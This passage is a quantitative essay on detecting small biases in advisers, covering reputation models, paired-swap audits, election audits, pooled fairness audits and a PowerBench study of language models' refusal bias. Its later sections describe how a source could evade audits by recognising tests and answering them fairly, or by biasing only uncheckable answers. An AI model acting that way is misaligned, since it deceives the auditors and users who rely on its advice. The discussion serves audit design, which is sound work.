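The inverse-square law applies here too, and the initial suspicion matters much less than the size of the bias.

These figures are averages, and individual readers' results vary widely by chance. After 23,000 answers from an adviser with a one-point bias, about one reader in six would still put the chance of bias below 5%, and another one in six would put it above 95%. Checking after every answer does not build up false alarms for the reader, as it does for an auditor who repeats a significance test. If the adviser is fair, the chance that the odds of bias ever rise 99-fold is at most one in 99.

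The reader also has to suspect roughly the right size of bias. If the reader suspects a bias of m and the true bias is ε, each answer changes the log-odds that the adviser is biased by about 4mε − 2m² on average, so suspicion tends to grow only if ε is more than half of m. If the adviser's true bias is one point, a reader who starts with a 1% suspicion of a ten-point bias would typically have lowered it to 0.2% after 100 answers.

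### An enemy who waits for an important case

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a reader who does not know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy and can judge only by what the adviser does. The decisions vary in importance, and after each one the reader learns whether the advice was true. An enemy who lies at the start loses all later influence, so an enemy may do better by giving accurate advice first and using the resulting trust to mislead the reader later.

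For example, suppose a lie gains the enemy $1 in an ordinary case and $500 in one case out of a thousand, and the reader never again trusts an adviser who has lied. If the enemy discounts future gains by 0.01% per case, the chance to lie in the next $500 case is worth about $455. The enemy therefore passes up the $1 lies and tells the truth in about a thousand cases before lying in a $500 case.

Even a thousand correct answers on minor matters are not evidence that a source is a friend, because an enemy using this strategy would have given the same answers. A correct answer is evidence of good intentions only if an enemy might have lied on that question.

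Deception is rare and large in this model because every lie is an outright error that the reader will discover. An adviser whose recommendations are all defensible doesn't have this reason to wait before giving biased advice.

### Market gurus whose mistakes look honest

In *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque extended Sobel's model to advisers who are sometimes wrong by accident. Their adviser is an insider or a market guru with private but unreliable information about an asset. An honest adviser announces what the information suggests. An opportunistic adviser can make a false announcement and, as Gelsomini describes the scheme, trade on the mispricing. If the asset's value later shows that the announcement was wrong, investors cannot tell whether the adviser lied or made a mistake.

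If an honest guru is right 80% of the time, an opportunist who reverses 5% of their announcements is right 77% of the time. Each wrong announcement multiplies the odds that the guru is an opportunist by only 1.15, and each right one multiplies them by 0.96. If honest gurus never made mistakes, the first lie would expose the opportunist. The table shows how long it takes investors to go from thinking there is a 1% chance that the guru is an opportunist to thinking there is a 50% chance, if they know how often an opportunist would lie.

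| Share of announcements reversed | Accuracy | Announcements to reach even odds | Lies told by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 6 | 6 |
| 20% | 68% | 115 | 23 |
| 5% | 77% | 1,700 | 85 |
| 1% | 79.4% | 41,000 | 410 |

An opportunist who lies a fifth as often can tell about five times as many lies, but needs about 25 times as many announcements to tell them. Credibility falls gradually, and a few correct announcements can restore some of it, so the opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly. Benabou and Laroque conclude that where investors cannot easily verify honesty, regulators may need to restrict insiders' trading. Such a rule removes the profit from lying, so it works even if nobody detects the lies.

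### A limit on how long forecasts can stay wrong

Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, used relative entropy to study a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived ones. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey of the field, set out the argument. Suppose a reader gives probability w to the true account of how the adviser behaves. The rest of the reader's belief may be spread over any other accounts, however mistaken. The reader then gives every possible sequence of answers at least w times its true probability, so the evidence that separates the truth from the reader's forecast of the whole sequence can never exceed ln(1/w). That total is also the sum of the expected errors in forecasting each answer from the earlier ones, which means that

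total expected forecasting error ≤ ln(1/w),

however many answers the adviser gives.

The original purpose of such bounds was to show how a firm or person benefits from a good reputation. In the survey's example, a firm saves money by making little effort, and customers order its customised product only if they think high effort is at least as likely as not. Suppose customers start out thinking there is a 1% chance that the firm is a kind that always makes high effort. Their total error is then at most ln 100, or 4.6. If the firm does make high effort every time and customers can see it, each period in which they think high effort less likely than not adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to their error, so there can be at most six such periods. If customers see only a signal that matches the firm's effort two times in three, each such period adds at least 0.057, so there can be at most 81 on average.

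The same total limits how far an adviser can shift decisions without the reader expecting it. Suppose the reader assigns 1% probability to the adviser's true strategy and otherwise expects fair advice. The table shows how long the adviser could keep the reader wrong by a constant amount before reaching the total of 4.6.

| Bias the reader does not expect | Answers | Decisions shifted |
|---|---|---|
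| 50 points | 6 | 3 |
| 10 points | 230 | 23 |
| 1 point | 23,000 | 230 |
| 0.1 point | 2.3 million | 2,300 |

If all decisions matter equally, a small constant bias again shifts the most decisions, up to about 1.5√n over n answers, or 4,800 out of 10 million.

When decisions differ in importance, an adviser limited to a given total of evidence does the most harm by making the bias on each decision proportional to its stakes. Suppose an adviser handles a million ordinary cases and 100 that each matter a thousand times as much. With a total of 4.6, the adviser would do the most harm with a bias of 15 points in the important cases and 0.015 points in the others. The important cases would account for 99% of the harm, so a reader gains most from scrutinising advice on the most important decisions. Unequal stakes therefore push even an adviser whose answers are all defensible towards the concentrated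 deception in Sobel's model.

The limit does not apply if the reader has never considered the true strategy, because w is then zero and ln(1/w) is infinite. It also assumes that the reader knows how the source's behaviour produces the answers. Deb and Ishii (2025), in *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, drop that assumption and give examples in which a long-lived player does much worse than the standard result guarantees, even though others think it may be committed to good behaviour. A fair adviser may likewise struggle to earn trust from readers who do not know what fair advice looks like.

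### Why a false reputation cannot last forever

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, asked whether a strategic player can pass for a committed one indefinitely. For an adviser, their assumptions mean the following:

- The adviser is either committed to fair advice or strategic, and never changes from one to the other.
- Any answer can come from either kind of adviser, so no single answer is proof, but long-run frequencies reveal how the adviser behaves.
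- When readers trust the adviser, a strategic one would gain in the short run by favouring A.
- Each reader makes one decision and sees the whole public record first.

They proved that in every equilibrium, readers almost surely learn that a strategic adviser is strategic.

The proof is by contradiction. If readers stayed uncertain forever, the record could not be helping them tell the two kinds of adviser apart, so they would have to expect the same fair advice from both. They would then follow the advice whatever the latest answer was. Sooner or later the strategic adviser would realise this and favour A, since one more biased answer would barely reduce their trust. But readers who understand the adviser's incentives would expect this bias, which contradicts their expectation of fair advice.

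A simpler version of the argument applies to equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the adviser's current reputation. If readers were sure that even a strategic adviser would be fair today, they could not learn from today's answer whether the adviser was strategic. The answer would then have no effect on the adviser's reputation, so a strategic adviser would have no reason to be fair.

Both arguments depend on noise. If readers could see every departure from fair advice, a single one could end their trust for good, and that threat could keep a strategic adviser fair forever. Readers would then receive only fair advice, though they would never learn the adviser's type. Noise removes the threat because each small departure reduces trust so little, and the accumulated departures then reveal the adviser's type.

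By Kakutani's theorem, a bias that shrinks fast enough cannot be detected with certainty, however many answers readers see. In this model, a strategic adviser would not keep shrinking its bias that way. Once the bias was tiny, any one answer would barely change readers' trust, and the adviser would gain by increasing the bias again.

An adviser often cannot observe how much readers trust it. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004) that their result also holds for such private reputations.

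### How a bias can last for years and still come to light

Benabou and Laroque describe opportunists whom investors never fully identify. Yet Cripps and colleagues note that in the same model, investors eventually learn the opportunist's type whenever behaviour depends only on current reputation. Both can be true because investors' beliefs approach certainty without ever reaching it. The theorems put no limit on how long learning takes, and an adviser may retire before the evidence builds up. After 10,000 answers with a one-percentage-point bias, a reader's suspicion would typically have risen only from 1% to 7%, although the bias would have changed 100 decisions.

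A more patient adviser biases each answer less but does more harm in total, because the bias lasts longer. Suppose the adviser values each decision less than the one before by a fraction 1/R, so that R is roughly the number of answers the adviser cares about. The reader knows what size of bias to look for, starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the adviser is biased, and leaves as soon as that chance reaches 50%. The most profitable constant bias is then about 1.4/√R. With an R of 10,000, the adviser would choose a bias of 1.4 percentage points and shift the equivalent of 87 decisions, counting later ones for less. With an R of one million, the best bias is 0.14 percentage points and the shift is 870 decisions.

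Patience also explains why a reputation can be valuable and still disappear. In the example where customers see only unreliable signals, the firm's average payoff would be 1 without a reputation. If customers start with a 1% belief that the firm always makes high effort, then by Gossner's argument it is guaranteed at least 1.75, provided that it values each period at least 99.85% as much as the one before. This guarantee is for the average payoff measured from the start, which gives distant periods little weight. Mailath and Samuelson point out that a sufficiently patient firm has an equilibrium with a payoff above 1.75 in which it almost certainly ends up making low effort in every period. As the customers' belief falls, the guarantee requires more patience, so it eventually stops applying to a firm with a fixed level of patience. At a belief of 0.01%, for example, the firm would have to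 value each period at least 99.92% as much as the one before.

Customers are therefore better off arriving early, while the firm is still protecting its reputation, because it has little left to protect later on.

Evidence accumulates only if later readers can see what earlier ones saw. Suppose 1,000 people each read 100 answers from an adviser with a one-point bias and don't share them. The probability each person assigns to bias rises only from 1% to about 1.02%. In a shared record, the same 100,000 answers would typically multiply the odds of bias by nearly 500 million. A source with a steady supply of new readers who don't share answers can therefore keep a constant bias far longer than the theorem suggests.

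Changes in the source also renew uncertainty about its bias. If an adviser's owner changes every 10,000 answers and each new owner might be fair or biased, evidence against one owner is little help in judging the next. Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of lasting reputations need a process like this, because uncertainty about a fixed type eventually disappears.

Readers may also learn about a source from evidence other than its answers, such as a leaked document about its motives. Mailath and Samuelson, drawing on work by Hu, analyse a firm whose customers see its effort and receive an independent clue about its type in every period. A false reputation can still benefit the firm when these clues are weak. If each clue is right only 60% of the time, a very patient firm's guaranteed payoff falls only from 2 to about 1.77, because unexpected high effort can outweigh many weak clues.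 The guarantee becomes worthless once the clues are right more than about 78% of the time.

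## How an auditor can detect smaller biases

A reader who judges an adviser by reputation has to take the answers as they come. An auditor can choose the questions, decide what to compare the answers with, and combine samples from many users. The power formula shows where each choice helps. To detect a difference of g between two rates, the auditor needs

n = 7.84 × variance / g²,

where 7.84 is 2.80² and the variance is that of a single observation. An auditor can lower the variance, enlarge the sample, and stop the source from hiding its bias during the audit. If a bias is still too small to find, better decision rules can limit the harm it does.

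### Asking the same question with the sides swapped

Suppose makers A and B each sell a product. The auditor describes both products and asks which one to buy, then asks again with the makers' names swapped. An adviser who judges only the products recommends the same product both times, and so recommends each maker once. The auditor therefore does not have to estimate the baseline, which is exactly one half however much better one product is.

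Each pair of answers scores +1 if the adviser recommends A's product both times, −1 if it recommends B's product both times, and 0 if it sticks with the same product. If a share d of pairs scores +1 or −1, the variance of the score is d − g², which is practically d when g is small. The auditor therefore needs

number of pairs = 7.84 × d / g².

If the names change the recommended product in 5% of pairs, detecting a one-point difference takes about 3,900 pairs, or 7,800 answers. Without pairing, the auditor would need about 39,000 answers in each of two groups, ten times as many in total.

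| Pairs in which the recommended product changes | Pairs needed for a one-point difference |
|---|---|
| 50% | 39,200 |
| 20% | 15,700 |
| 5% | 3,920 |
| 1% | about 780 |

Only the pairs that change give evidence about direction. In the 5% row, 3% of pairs change in A's favour and 2% in B's, so the changed pairs split 60 to 40, a ten-point bias. Detecting that bias takes 196 changed pairs, and since only 5% of pairs change, the auditor needs 3,920 pairs in total. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no data, tests whether the changed pairs split as tosses of a fair coin would.

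In the last row every change favours A, so d equals g and the required sample grows with 1/g instead of 1/g². The earlier proof that every test needs a sample that grows with 1/g² does not apply here, because it assumes independent answers and the two answers in a pair are closely related.

An adviser with a bias of ε recommends a given product ε more often than it should when A makes it and ε less often when B does. The recommendation rate therefore differs by 2ε between the two versions. If the recommendation changes in 5% of pairs, detecting a one-point bias takes 980 pairs, or 1,960 answers, compared with 19,600 in an ordinary tally.

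The gain shrinks if answers change for other reasons. An adviser that chose at random would change its recommendation in half of all pairs, and the auditor would again need 19,600 answers, but would still not have to know the baseline. Recording errors also shrink the gain. If a grader misreads 3% of answers at random, the share of pairs that change rises from 5% to about 10%, and the number of pairs needed to detect a one-point difference rises from 3,920 to about 9,100.

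The swap must also leave everything else unchanged. If maker B's customers really do wait longer for repairs, an adviser has a good reason to prefer A's product, and the auditor is again unsure of the baseline.

### Swapping nationalities in requests for power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) used pairs to test 24 language models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. The study included 576 requests for help with changing who holds power. In some, the user would gain power at nobody's expense, while in others another party would lose power, whether or not the user gained any. The study also included 192 control requests that shifted no power but were of kinds that models often refuse. In full, it collected 495,936 responses.

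In the main comparison, each request came from a user on the American side about someone on the Chinese side, and then the other way round. The refusal rates of the two versions differed by at most 1.7 percentage points for any type of request. The researchers measured each model's bias from the requests on which its decision changed, as

(b − c) / (b + c),

where b and c are the numbers of changes towards and away from refusal. The result is 0 if the changes go equally often in both directions and 1 or −1 if they all go the same way.

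The power-shifting requests formed 1,152 such pairs for each model, and an average of 134 of them changed. By the usual formula, the smallest split detectable with 134 changes is about 62 to 38, a difference of 2.8 points in refusal rates. With the same number of requests in two unpaired groups, the smallest detectable difference would be between four and five points.

The models' bias scores, ignoring direction, averaged 0.14 more than chance would produce. Chance alone gives a positive average because even a fair model's changes rarely split exactly in half. Two comparisons suggest that the method did not cause the bias. Swapping two neutral countries gave an excess of −0.004, and the control requests also showed no detectable excess. The shared direction was clearest for requests to take power from someone without gaining any, where the odds of refusal were 17% lower when the target was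 on the American side.

Swapping the user's and the target's nationalities at once can hide a bias completely. When Martorell and colleagues estimated the effect of each nationality separately, they found that models refused Chinese users more often than American ones, and requests about Chinese targets more often than those about American ones. In the control requests, the two effects were about equally strong, so they cancelled out in the swapped pairs.

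China's allies in the study are also poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions than America's, so the models may have been reacting to those traits rather than to the alliances. All 24 models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and 20 of them with as little random variation as their providers allow. Less random variation makes the test more sensitive because fewer changes happen by chance, but people who use the models with other settings may see a different bias.

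### 83,643 job applications

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) measured the benefit of pairing in a field experiment. They sent 83,643 fictitious applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most jobs received four pairs, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. The researchers randomly assigned qualifications and other details.

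Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names. The estimated gap was 2.05 percentage points, twelve times its standard error of 0.17. An experiment this precise has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.47 points.

The same applications gave a less precise comparison of men and women, which was unpaired because the researchers assigned male and female names at random without balancing them within each job. The standard error for sex was 0.30 points, almost exactly what 83,643 independent applications would give. Some employers contact nearly everyone and others hardly anyone, and comparing Black and white applicants for the same job removes that variation. The comparison of men and women would have needed about three times as many applications to match the precision of the comparison by race.

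There was much less data for each company. The overall standard error implies a standard error of about 1.8 points for a typical company, which gives a detection limit of about 4.9 points. The average gap was only 2.1 points. Kline and colleagues still identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants. They limited the expected share of false accusations to 5%, or about one company in the 23, whereas the Bonferroni correction limits the chance of making even one. They also used the results for all 108 companies to judge each one. Because discrimination against Black applicants was common, a large gap at one company was less likely to be due to chance. The 23 companies accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

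### 60,000 ballots or 620

Checking answers against a known truth can reduce the sample size needed even more than pairing. Election audits show the difference this makes, because auditors can check the same result with or without a record of how the machine read each ballot.

In a risk-limiting audit, auditors examine randomly chosen paper ballots by hand until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, officials count every ballot by hand. The risk limit α is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong result. In ballot polling, the simplest form, auditors just tally the votes in the sample, as an auditor tallies an adviser's recommendations.

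If the winner leads a two-candidate race by a margin of m, its share of the vote is 1/2 + m/2. The margin is therefore equivalent to a directional bias of m/2, and each ballot provides about 2(m/2)², or m²/2, of relative entropy. The audit stops when the evidence reaches ln(1/α), which on average takes about

2 ln(1/α) / m² ballots.

At a 5% risk limit and a 1% margin, that is about 60,000 ballots.

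In a comparison audit, auditors check each sampled ballot against the machine's record of it. Misreading one ballot can add at most two votes to the reported winner's lead, by taking a vote from the loser and giving it to the winner. If the reported margin is a fraction m of the ballots and the reported winner really lost, the machine must have misread at least a fraction m/2 of them. By the 3/q rule for outright errors, a sample of about 6/m ballots has a 95% chance of including at least one misread ballot. For a 1% margin that is 600 ballots, or about 620 with a practical method that allows for an occasional harmless discrepancy.

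| Margin | Ballot polling | Comparison with machine records |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 62 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 620 |
| 0.1% | 6 million | 6,200 |

The literature agrees with these growth rates. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) gives the cost of polling as approximately quadratic in 1/m and the cost of comparison as approximately linear. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) puts the initial sample for a comparison audit at about 10/m for a stricter risk limit of 1%. (The same argument for that limit gives 9.2/m, because ln(100) is 4.6.)

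In *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020), the sample sizes for the 2016 presidential election closely follow the inverse square of the margin. For a 90% chance of confirming the result in the first round, BRAVO, an established ballot-polling method, needs 122 ballots in Alabama, where the margin was 28.75%, and 65,051 in Florida, where it was 1.24%. Florida's sample is 533 times as large, close to the 538 predicted by the inverse square. The paper's own method needs 28% fewer ballots in Florida and 23% fewer in Alabama, so a better test again mainly changes the constant factor.

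Polling is good enough when margins are wide. Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, calculated that a 1% sample of the 2016 ballots would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the reported winner in 42 states. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) explains that many officials prefer comparison because polling is so costly at margins below 1%, even though such margins are uncommon.

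A comparison audit needs fewer ballots than a polling audit but better records. The voting system must store its reading of every ballot and link each reading to its paper ballot, and officials need an inventory of where the ballots are. In the 2026 paper's model of a California election with a 3% margin, replacing the usual inventory with a statistically checked one made comparison audits about 438 times faster and polling audits about 27 times faster. In that model, preparing the records takes far longer than reading the ballots.

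An auditor can check a voting machine's reading against the mark on the paper ballot, but for much advice, no document shows which of two defensible options the adviser should have recommended. Some advice can be checked later, for example when a product fails or a forecast date passes. Even then, one wrong answer does not prove bias if fair advisers also make mistakes.

The auditor can instead use the formula for pairs to compare the mistakes that favour A with those that favour B. Suppose a fair adviser wrongly recommends A in 1% of cases and B in another 1%, while a biased adviser wrongly recommends A in 2% and B in 1%. Mistakes then make up 3% of the biased adviser's answers, and those favouring A exceed those favouring B by one percentage point. Detecting this difference takes about 2,350 checked answers, compared with 299 to find an outright error that occurs in 1% of answers and 19,600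 for a plain tally.

This calculation assumes that honest mistakes are equally common in both directions and that the auditor can check a fair sample of the advice. A strategic source that knew which answers would become checkable could answer those accurately and favour A on the rest.

### Pooling answers from many users

If 1,000 users with 100 answers each combine their records, the minimum detectable bias falls from 14 points to 0.44. They may be unable to share the records openly, because questions to an adviser can contain medical or financial details. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which participants share only counts. The participants measure how much more often a language model gives a positive decision for one group of people than for another. Each participant questions the model with its own cases and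 reports the number of cases and positive decisions for each group. The participants add up these counts instead of averaging their estimates, because an average gives a participant with very few cases from one group as much weight as one with many.

A dishonest participant can ruin the total by inventing counts. In one experiment with 20 honest participants, the true gap between the groups was 22.8 points, and the audit would pass any model with a gap of five points or less. Two dishonest participants were enough to make the model pass.

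To prevent this, Biswas and colleagues divide the audit into rounds, limit how many cases each participant can report per round, and compare each new report with the same participant's earlier ones. An honest participant keeps drawing from the same set of cases, so its rates vary only by chance. A liar who keeps adjusting its counts to cancel out the honest ones produces sudden jumps in its rates. A report that is S standard deviations from the expected value gets a weight of 1/(1 + S)².

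The researchers tested this on a model that identified people's occupations from short biographies, with 20 honest participants and between one and 19 liars.

| Method | Audits that wrongly passed the model | Average error in the measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 15.8 points |
| Median of the participants' rates | 24% | 13.5 points |
| Average without the extreme rates | 41% | 9.0 points |
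| Comparison with earlier reports | 3% | 3.4 points |

The median and the trimmed average performed badly because they also discard honest participants whose cases are unusual.

The defence was weakest when the bias was closest to the permitted limit. Nineteen liars among 39 participants still made the audit pass a model with a 6.3-point gap in 20% of runs. The average error of 3.4 points is also much larger than a one-point bias, though the error was only 0.6 points for the model with the smallest gap.

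A liar who reports the same false rate in every round produces no sudden jump for the defence to detect. Biswas and colleagues point out that such a liar can no longer adapt to the honest reports, but hiding a small bias may not require adapting. Suppose 100 users contribute equally to a pooled tally and the adviser recommends A in 51% of cases. If two users always report that it never recommended A, the pooled rate falls to 49.98% and the tally no longer shows the bias. To detect a one-point bias, the auditor therefore needs almost every contributor to be honest, or a way to verify their records.

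Pooling can also hide biases that point in opposite directions. In the hiring experiment, men and women were equally likely to hear from employers on average, but the gap varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An auditor should therefore keep separate tallies as well as the combined one.

### Sources that recognise an audit

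All these calculations assume that the source treats the auditor's questions like anyone else's. Suppose it recognises a share r of them as tests and answers those fairly. The auditor then measures a bias of only (1 − r)ε, and the sample grows to

n = 1.96 / [(1 − r)²ε²].

To detect a one-point bias, the auditor needs 78,400 answers if the source recognises half the questions and 1.96 million if it recognises 90%. If it recognises all of them, no sample is large enough.

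Auditors can try to make their tests look ordinary. Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs of applications to the same job so that employers would be less likely to notice the experiment. In the pooled audit, participants use their own real cases, and Biswas and colleagues assume that the company running the model cannot tell these from normal requests. They cite earlier studies on the possibility that a company answers auditors differently from other users.

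A safer method is to sample answers that the source has already given to real users. Similarly, in a comparison audit of an election, the voting system has to commit to its records, and observers can roll dice in public to start the random selection of ballots. An auditor of advice could require the source to store every answer in a form that nobody can alter before drawing the sample.

The sampling method of Ottoboni and colleagues would suit a continuous stream of advice. They include each ballot with a fixed probability, independently of the others, so polling places can start sampling on election night without a central list. Sampling 10 million answers this way with a probability of 1% gives about 100,000 answers and a detection limit of 0.44 points. The source must not control the random selection or learn its result before answering.

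A sample from ordinary use also covers the questions people really ask, in the proportions they ask them. But real questions seldom come in swapped pairs, so the auditor again has to know the baseline.

The auditor can combine the two methods by taking a real question and its answer, then submitting a swapped version of the question. If the source recognises the swapped version and answers it fairly, the difference falls from 2ε to ε, and the auditor needs four times as many pairs. A source that leaned towards B whenever it recognised a swapped version could hide the difference entirely. The auditor can make swapped questions harder to recognise by having ordinary users submit them.

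### Limiting the harm from undetected bias

Some bias will remain below any detection limit, but people who rely on the advice can reduce its effect, for example by consulting several sources. Suppose three advisers vote on each decision and only one of them is biased. Its vote matters only when the other two disagree. If they disagree in 10% of cases, and the bias is no stronger in those cases than in others, a bias of one percentage point changes about 0.1% of decisions. Assigning each decision to one of the three at random would instead change about 0.33%.

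Voting can make matters worse if the advisers share the same bias, because it partly cancels their random errors but not the bias. If each adviser recommends A 51% of the time and they choose independently, the majority of three recommends A 51.5% of the time, and the majority of nine does so 52.5% of the time.

*PowerBench* found that models refused more often in some languages than in others, but each model had its own pattern and the differences largely cancelled across models. The bias in how models treated the two geopolitical sides did not cancel, because American and Chinese models on average leaned the same way. Consulting models from both countries would therefore reduce the language bias but not the geopolitical one. An auditor should test whether sources lean in the same direction before relying on their independence.

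Requiring a wider margin of victory protects votes and other threshold decisions from small biases. Suppose 10,000 people follow an adviser's recommendations when they vote, and an audit has shown that any bias is probably below half a percentage point. Such a bias adds at most 50 votes to A's expected tally, and chance adds more than 82 votes only 5% of the time. If A needs at least 5,133 votes to win and the electorate is otherwise evenly split, A will win with a half-point bias only about 5% of the time, instead of 84% under a simple majority.

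Applying the same rule to B leaves every tally from 4,868 to 5,132 undecided. Those contests need another method, such as a second vote without the adviser. If the underlying splits vary around 50–50 with a standard deviation of ten points, as in the earlier example of 1,000 contests, about one contest in ten would be undecided. Risk-limiting audits have a similar safeguard. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) notes that a very close result may lead to a full hand count. The safeguard can also delay a genuine result. If 52% of voters favoured A and the adviser had no bias, A would reach 5,133 votes only about 91% of the time.

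The third option is to cap the number of decisions that rely on any one source. Suppose an auditor can read 100,000 answers about 10 million decisions. If one source handles them all, the earlier bound on the aggregate shift implies that it could move 3,162 decisions while raising the chance of detection by no more than ten percentage points. If ten sources handle a million decisions each and the auditor reads 10,000 answers from each, one biased source could move only 1,000 decisions under the same limit.

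If all ten sources shared a bias of that size, together they would move 10,000 decisions. The auditor can lower the limit to 3,162 by also combining the ten tallies. A cap still limits the damage if the audit fails completely. With a baseline of one half, a source that handles a million decisions can move at most 500,000, even if it recognises every test and recommends A to everyone else.
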